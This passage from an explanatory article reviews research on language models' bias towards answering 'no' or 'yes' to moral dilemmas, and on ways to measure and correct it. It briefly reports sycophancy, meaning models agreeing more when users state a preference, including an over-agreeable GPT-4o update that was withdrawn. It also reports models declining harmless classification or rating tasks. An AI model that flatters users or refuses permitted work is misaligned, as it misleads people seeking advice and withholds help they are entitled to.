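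Sharpening would have the opposite effect on dilemmas where the model has a firm view. With a stance of 0.5, the same change in *s* shrinks the gap from about 5 points to 2. Researchers could test for sharpening by checking whether a chat model contradicts itself more than its base model on balanced dilemmas and less on settled ones. If fine-tuning had strengthened the push towards "no", *w* would be larger in the chat model. Huang's estimates of *s* for 23 configurations of chat models ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, which is wide enough for sharpening to matter. However, Huang didn't test any base models.

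A model might also learn "no" as part of an answer format. Instruction tuning trains it to give a short reply when the user asks for one, and the training examples may happen to favour one word or the option listed last. The bias would then come from how the model learned to format answers rather than from learning to refuse.

Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this explanation. With reasoning turned off, it had one of the strongest leans towards "no" among recent models, at 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. Huang attributes 0.70 of this to the word "no" and 0.21 to its position as the last option. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced their meanings and order, the model showed no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed.

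If refusal training had taught this model to reject proposals, the preference should have persisted after the change to letters. Refusal training may still have made the word "no" more likely without affecting the verdict. But this explanation makes almost the same predictions as a learned answer format, and telling them apart would require comparing training data.

### Newer models and agreement with the user

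If refusal training reliably biased models towards rejection, recent models should show that bias, since their developers still train them to refuse. Huang finds that several of the newest models instead tend to affirm whatever the question proposes, and that GPT-5.6 Luna has the strongest such tendency. Neither release date nor size predicts which biases a model has. In OMIT, Gemini-2.0-flash answered "yes" to both versions of a question more often than it answered "no" to both. These results show that a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without becoming more likely to reject everything else. They don't rule out an effect of refusal training, because developers may have trained these models in ways that offset it.

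Parikh's study finds a trend across model generations that could look like growing caution. The first version, from July 2026, covered 45 models. Older models agreed more with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", while newer ones agreed less. The October revision extended the study to 106 models and found the same reversal in five of six model families, all except DeepSeek's. The effect of adding "right?" went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol.

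The reversal depends on how the neutral question is worded. When the question named both options, the trend was weaker and depended heavily on OpenAI's models. When the question was "Should I go with Luna?", even old models agreed less after "right?", and there was no clear trend across generations.

The pattern also doesn't look like a general habit of saying "no". Agreement rose in all but one of the 106 models when the user announced a preference without adding "right?", by an average of 24 points across the panel. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often with "right?" but 48 points more often after "I've settled on Luna". The word "no" doesn't explain the resistance either. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, 48 of the 49 models that had clearly resisted "right?" still agreed less often when the question included it. The effect was about the same for matters of taste as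 for decisions such as whether to buy or rent a home, although a cautious model might be expected to resist more when the stakes are higher.

Some of these models may have learned to avoid flattering users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively agreeable, and Parikh notes that the company later documented a training reward targeting this problem. Rewarding a model for disagreeing with users could make "no" more common without any examples of refusals. But Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, resists "right?" as strongly as GPT-6.1 Sol does, so OpenAI's response to the incident can't explain the resistance in every model. Parikh doesn't claim to have identified the cause. None of the four open training pipelines produced the resistance, which suggests that newer commercial models go through a training step that those pipelines lack.

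The changes can be irregular, as they are in Anthropic's Opus models. The table lists the models in order of release, with each one's share of "yes" answers to questions such as "Should I go with Luna?"

| Model | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% |

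Some of the missing "yes" answers may be refusals to choose between two harmless options, but the swings are too large and uneven to fit a steady increase in caution. They look more like side effects of changes to each model's training, and the company may not have intended or noticed these effects.

### Why ratings can miss the contradiction

Maier argues that having people rate a model's responses, a common way to align it with human preferences, is "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases". A likely reason is that raters usually compare replies to a single request. "No, stay on the call and check on your roommate afterwards" is reasonable advice to someone who asks whether to leave, and "No, your roommate needs you more" is reasonable advice to someone who asks whether to stay, but the two replies contradict each other. A rater who sees only one of these conversations has no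 reason to mark the reply down, and adding more raters who also see only one wouldn't reveal the contradiction.

The raters' own intuitions may also contribute to the bias. 404 Media quotes the paper's claim that the preferences of laypeople and of the researchers who develop the models "can be a bad guide to moral AI". If raters share the human preference for inaction, training on their ratings will reinforce it, and a model with a higher average rating could be more biased.

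Maier recommends using methods from cognitive psychology to test systematically for inconsistent responses. A developer could ask both questions in a flip pair and lower the model's score when its answers conflict. The developer would still have to check that the model had a settled view, because a model that always chose inaction would pass this test if the default stayed the same.

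## Ways of asking that recover one verdict

A model that answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may still favour one course of action, and several ways of asking can reveal which. Most of them are more practical for a researcher who can send hundreds of prompts than for a person who wants advice once.

### Balanced pairs

The simplest remedy is to ask questions of both polarities, list "yes" first in half of them and "no" first in the other half, and average the model's support for one course of action over all the questions. As in the phone call example, this cancels out both the lean towards "no" and any preference for rejecting whatever the question proposes.

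The average becomes less informative as the bias grows. A model that says "no" to everything averages 50%, whatever its view. More generally, if support differs by a gap *g* between the two questions, the average can be at most (1 − *g*)/2 away from 50%. Huang found a gap of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning when "yes" was listed first, so the average must be within 5 percentage points of 50%, whatever the model's view. When "no" was listed first, the gap works out at 0.48, which allows a difference of up to about 26 points. Using both orders therefore helps, although about 35% of this model's replies with "no" first were not a readable "yes" or "no".

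The result also depends on the wording of the opposite question. For three models, Huang fully reworded the question, as Cheung and colleagues did, instead of just swapping "approve" for "oppose". The two methods ordered the dilemmas similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. But on a scale from −1 (always follow the moral rule) to +1 (always choose the greater good), the average stance moved from −0.24 to −0.02 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from −0.14 to +0.04 for Sonnet 4.5. Both models leaned more strongly towards "no" on the reworded questions, which would pull their averages towards zero. GPT-5.6 Luna's average did not clearly change.

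Balancing a benchmark takes little extra work, since it needs as few as four prompts per dilemma. Huang used 48, with each of 12 wordings in both polarities and both orders. Balancing doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot one question, because the answer is as biased as before.

### Ratings

A model can also rate the two courses of action. Huang asks how acceptable each one is, on a scale such as 0 to 10, and takes the difference between the average ratings as the model's stance. The model has no "yes" or "no" to favour, and a tendency to give high ratings cancels out because it raises both.

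Across dilemmas, the ratings correlate fairly well with balanced yes-or-no answers. Without reasoning, the correlation was 0.88 for Haiku 4.5, 0.81 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for GPT-5.6 Luna. With the fully reworded questions, it was 0.82, 0.69 and 0.86. These correlations wouldn't reveal a bias that shifted every rating by the same amount.

Ratings depend on wording too, but less. A model's stance on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms of the rating question, on the same scale from −1 to +1. Chance variation between repeats of one prompt explained only about a tenth of this in the typical model, and 40% of repeated prompts got the same rating every time. The largest source of variation was whether the question asked what is "acceptable", what is "right" or what one "should" do. Switching from a 10-point to a 100-point scale made little difference. A researcher with a fixed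 budget would therefore learn more by asking a question in ten different wordings than by repeating the same wording ten times.

The main drawback of ratings is that they don't show what a model would advise. A model that rates one course 6 and the other 5 slightly prefers the first, but it may not recommend it. Some models also don't always give a rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes discussed a dilemma but declined to rate it, mostly in the two dilemmas about assisted suicide. Huang treats the scale as meaningful only within a model, so a stance of 0.4 in one model is not necessarily stronger than 0.3 in another.

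### Free text and a second model

Another option is to let the model answer in its own words and have a second model record which course it chose. Huang did this with 12 general instructions, one of which was to state the single thing the model would do, without using "yes", "no" or a letter. The instructions don't name either course, so the model has no proposal to affirm or reject. The second model classifies the reply as choosing the greater good, following the moral rule or making no clear commitment.

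The models rarely hedged. Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 model configurations and had two language models read them, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family. Both readers found a commitment to the same course of action in 97.5% of the replies. When both classified a reply, they agreed 99.3% of the time. In all 159 disagreements, one reader found a commitment and the other found none.

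Even the remaining 2.5%, or 564 replies, overstates the hedging, because the Claude reader refused to classify 294 of them, all about two veterinary dilemmas. The GPT reader found a commitment in 291 of those 294. There were only 114 replies, about 0.5% of the total, in which neither reader found a commitment.

A second model can have its own biases, so Huang also tested the readers. Swapping the order of their answer options or giving the options neutral labels never made a reader switch its classification of a reply from one course to the other, but it occasionally changed whether the reader counted the reply as a commitment.

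The main uncertainty is where to draw the line between replies that commit to a verdict and replies that don't. The GPT reader recorded "no clear commitment" 260 times and the Claude reader 124 times. Huang classified 120 deliberately difficult replies without seeing the readers' verdicts, and agreed with the Claude reader on 88% of those it had classified and with the GPT reader on 78%. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a reply committed to a verdict. When Huang reread 25 replies, 88% of the classifications stayed the same, so part of the difficulty is that some replies are ambiguous. For example, "I would probably report him, but only after talking to him" could reasonably be classified as a commitment or not. Nobody else checked the readers' work, and a second human coder would strengthen this evidence.

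The free-text verdicts had a median correlation across configurations of 0.87 with both the ratings and the balanced yes-or-no answers. The lowest correlation with the balanced answers was 0.70, for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, whose free-text verdicts had a correlation of 0.84 with its ratings. One would expect this gap if the model's strong lean towards "no" had removed most of its view from the balanced average.

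Agreement between the three measures is good evidence that the models have fairly stable views on these dilemmas. But all three use the same stories, with the same default and the same descriptions of the two options. If a story makes one option sound more natural, or if the model prefers whichever option involves doing nothing (omission bias), all three measures will be skewed in the same way. Free-text answers remove the bias toward particular answer words, but not omission bias.

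### Correcting the answer probabilities

A researcher who can see the probabilities a model gives to "yes" and "no" can adjust them instead of changing the question. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova tried two corrections on factual questions.

The first method measures the model's preference for "yes" or "no" before it sees any question. The researcher gives the model only the start-of-text marker, records the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", and subtracts them from the scores for each real question. This correction was unreliable, and its effect depended on the questions and the prompt. It removed as little as 56% of the average bias in one case, and in another it overcorrected so far that the bias reversed and became slightly larger than before. Accuracy fell in three of the four conditions.

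The second correction estimates the bias from the questions themselves:

1. Split the questions into five equal parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other four, calculate the average log-probability of "yes" and of "no".
3. Take half the difference between those averages and call it *c*. It is positive if the model leans towards "yes".
4. For each question in the part set aside, subtract *c* from the score for "yes" and add it to the score for "no". The higher score is the corrected answer.
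5. Repeat until each part has had its turn.

(The paper gives the signs in step 4 the other way round. With *c* defined this way, that would double the average lean, so it is presumably a slip.)

Suppose "no" scores 1.2 higher than "yes" on average, which makes *c* equal to −0.6. On a question where "no" leads by only 0.4, the correction gives "yes" a lead of 0.8, so the method counts a smaller-than-average lead for "no" as a "yes".

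This correction removed nearly all the average bias. Accuracy rose by 1.4% and 2.1% on the two sets of questions when the prompt contained only the question, and by 7.2% and 5.3% when it also contained an instruction and two worked examples. These are relative gains, so a rise of 7.2% would take a model from 60% correct to about 64%.

The method needs the probabilities because a "no" alone doesn't show how close the model came to saying "yes". Chat windows don't display them, and many commercial services don't supply them. Sampling the same question many times gives a rough estimate, but it fails where the bias is strongest, because 100 "no" answers out of 100 show only that "yes" is rare.

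Bhatt and Ivanova also rely on sets in which "yes" is the right answer exactly half the time. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, but flip pairs could serve the same purpose, because a consistent respondent should say "yes" to one question in each pair. A developer could estimate *c* from many pairs and then apply it to a single user's question, which averaging can't do. None of these studies has tested this on moral dilemmas. The correction may not transfer well between sets of questions, since the models' bias often changed direction from one set to another. In a related test on ten new dilemmas, Huang used results from the original 20 to predict Haiku 4.5's lean towards "no". The predicted average was close (0.44, against 0.49 observed), but predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.20), so a correction like this could fix a benchmark's total and still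 give many users the wrong answer.

### Prompts that make the model think first

Lee and colleagues tested whether a better prompt could reduce the double "no" answers on OMIT, where "no" always means leaving the default alone. They compared a direct answer with four alternatives, all of which still ended in "yes" or "no":

- **Reason first.** The model thinks step by step before it answers.
- **State a principle first.** The model gives its moral position in one sentence, without using "yes", "no" or the question's verb, and then applies it.
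- **Argue against a first answer.** The model gives a tentative answer, makes the best case for the opposite and answers again.
- **Imagine the reversed case.** The model gives a tentative answer, imagines the same situation with the opposite default and then answers the original question.

The table shows the average rates for the eight models in the main test.

| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
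|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Argue against a first answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reversed case | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Asking for reasoning before the answer cut double "no" answers by 16 points, but consistent answers rose by only half that amount. The rest of the shift was to double "yes" answers, which are just as contradictory. Asking for a principle before the answer cut double "no" answers by about 9 points, with a similar split.

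The results for individual pairs look somewhat better. Lee and colleagues followed 517 pairs that had received two "no" answers under the direct prompt. When the models reasoned first, 270 of these pairs became consistent (52%), 174 stayed the same (34%) and 73 changed to two "yes" answers (14%). Those 73 account for only about half of the overall rise in double "yes" answers, so the rest must have come from pairs the models had previously answered consistently.

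When the models reasoned before answering, almost exactly half of all answers were "no", down from 62%. They still contradicted themselves on 28% of the pairs, so the even split does not show that the bias had gone. Reasoning also affected individual models differently. Gemma-3-27B went from leaning towards "no" to leaning towards "yes", and Llama-3.1-70B, the most consistent model under the direct prompt, became less consistent (from 84% to 75%).

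Llama-3.1-8B distorts the average for the prompt that asks models to state a principle first. Its double "no" answers rose from 49% to 90% with this prompt, while those of the other seven models fell from 27% to 11%. The share of consistent answers among those seven rose from 66% to 76%, slightly more than with reasoning first (74%). The prompt may be too complicated for a small model, though Gemma-3-12B handled it.

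Lee and colleagues suggest that the two harmful prompts fail because the model answers "no" early and then justifies that answer. This is plausible, since both prompts require a tentative answer and the two helpful ones don't. But the prompts differ in other ways. For example, imagining the reversed case could make a model mix up the two versions. The researchers could test their explanation by removing the tentative answer from each harmful prompt and keeping the other steps.

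Evidence that moral principles cause the improvement is also limited. Lee and colleagues searched the reasoning for language about principles, duties or ethical theories. They found it in 61% of the pairs that became consistent, 62% of those that became two "yes" answers, and 45% of those that stayed at two "no" answers. Such language is more common when a model changes its answers, whether or not the change is an improvement.

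### Asking a chatbot for advice

Someone who wants advice should avoid asking for a yes or no. A question like "I'm deciding whether to stay in my job or leave. What would you do, and why?" proposes neither course and lets the model explain what its answer depends on. Asking for the considerations before the verdict is also better than asking for a verdict and then a counterargument. Stating a preference is a bad idea, since Parikh found that it made nearly every model agree more.

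For an important decision, it is worth asking again in a new conversation with the two options in the opposite order. In the same conversation, the model can see its first answer and may just stick to it. A third conversation can reverse the default, for example by saying that you have already resigned and could still withdraw your notice. In OMIT, telling the model to imagine the reversed case made matters worse, but here the model answers that case separately. The advice may change for a good reason, such as the awkwardness of withdrawing a resignation. If it changes without one, the verdict isn't worth much, although the considerations the model raised may still be useful.

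### What evaluators should report

An average stance should be reported with the gap between the two question forms, because a model that splits evenly between the two options and a model that always says "no" both average 50%. Huang also recommends reporting how much the result varies across equivalent wordings. A model with a small gap may still be biased, since a bias towards the word "no" can hide a preference for affirming what the question proposes. Checking for this requires neutral labels such as A and B. Researchers making claims about omission bias must also reverse the default, and should report double "yes" answers as well as double "no" answers.

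Results should also include refusals and unreadable replies. Huang's software initially failed to read 35% of the yes-or-no replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum reasoning. All but one of those 2,400 replies were readable answers, with "yes" or "no" in bold or italics and a full stop. Including them reduced the estimated bias towards "no" from 0.16 to 0.11.

Evaluators should also report the date and method of access. Between June and August 2026, an option-order effect in Sonnet 4.6 roughly halved even though the model name stayed the same, while the model's lean towards "no" stayed at 0.27. Some tools also add text the researcher never sees. By default, the Claude command-line tool put 17,766 characters of software-engineering instructions before each dilemma. Sending the prompts directly to the model's API avoids this.
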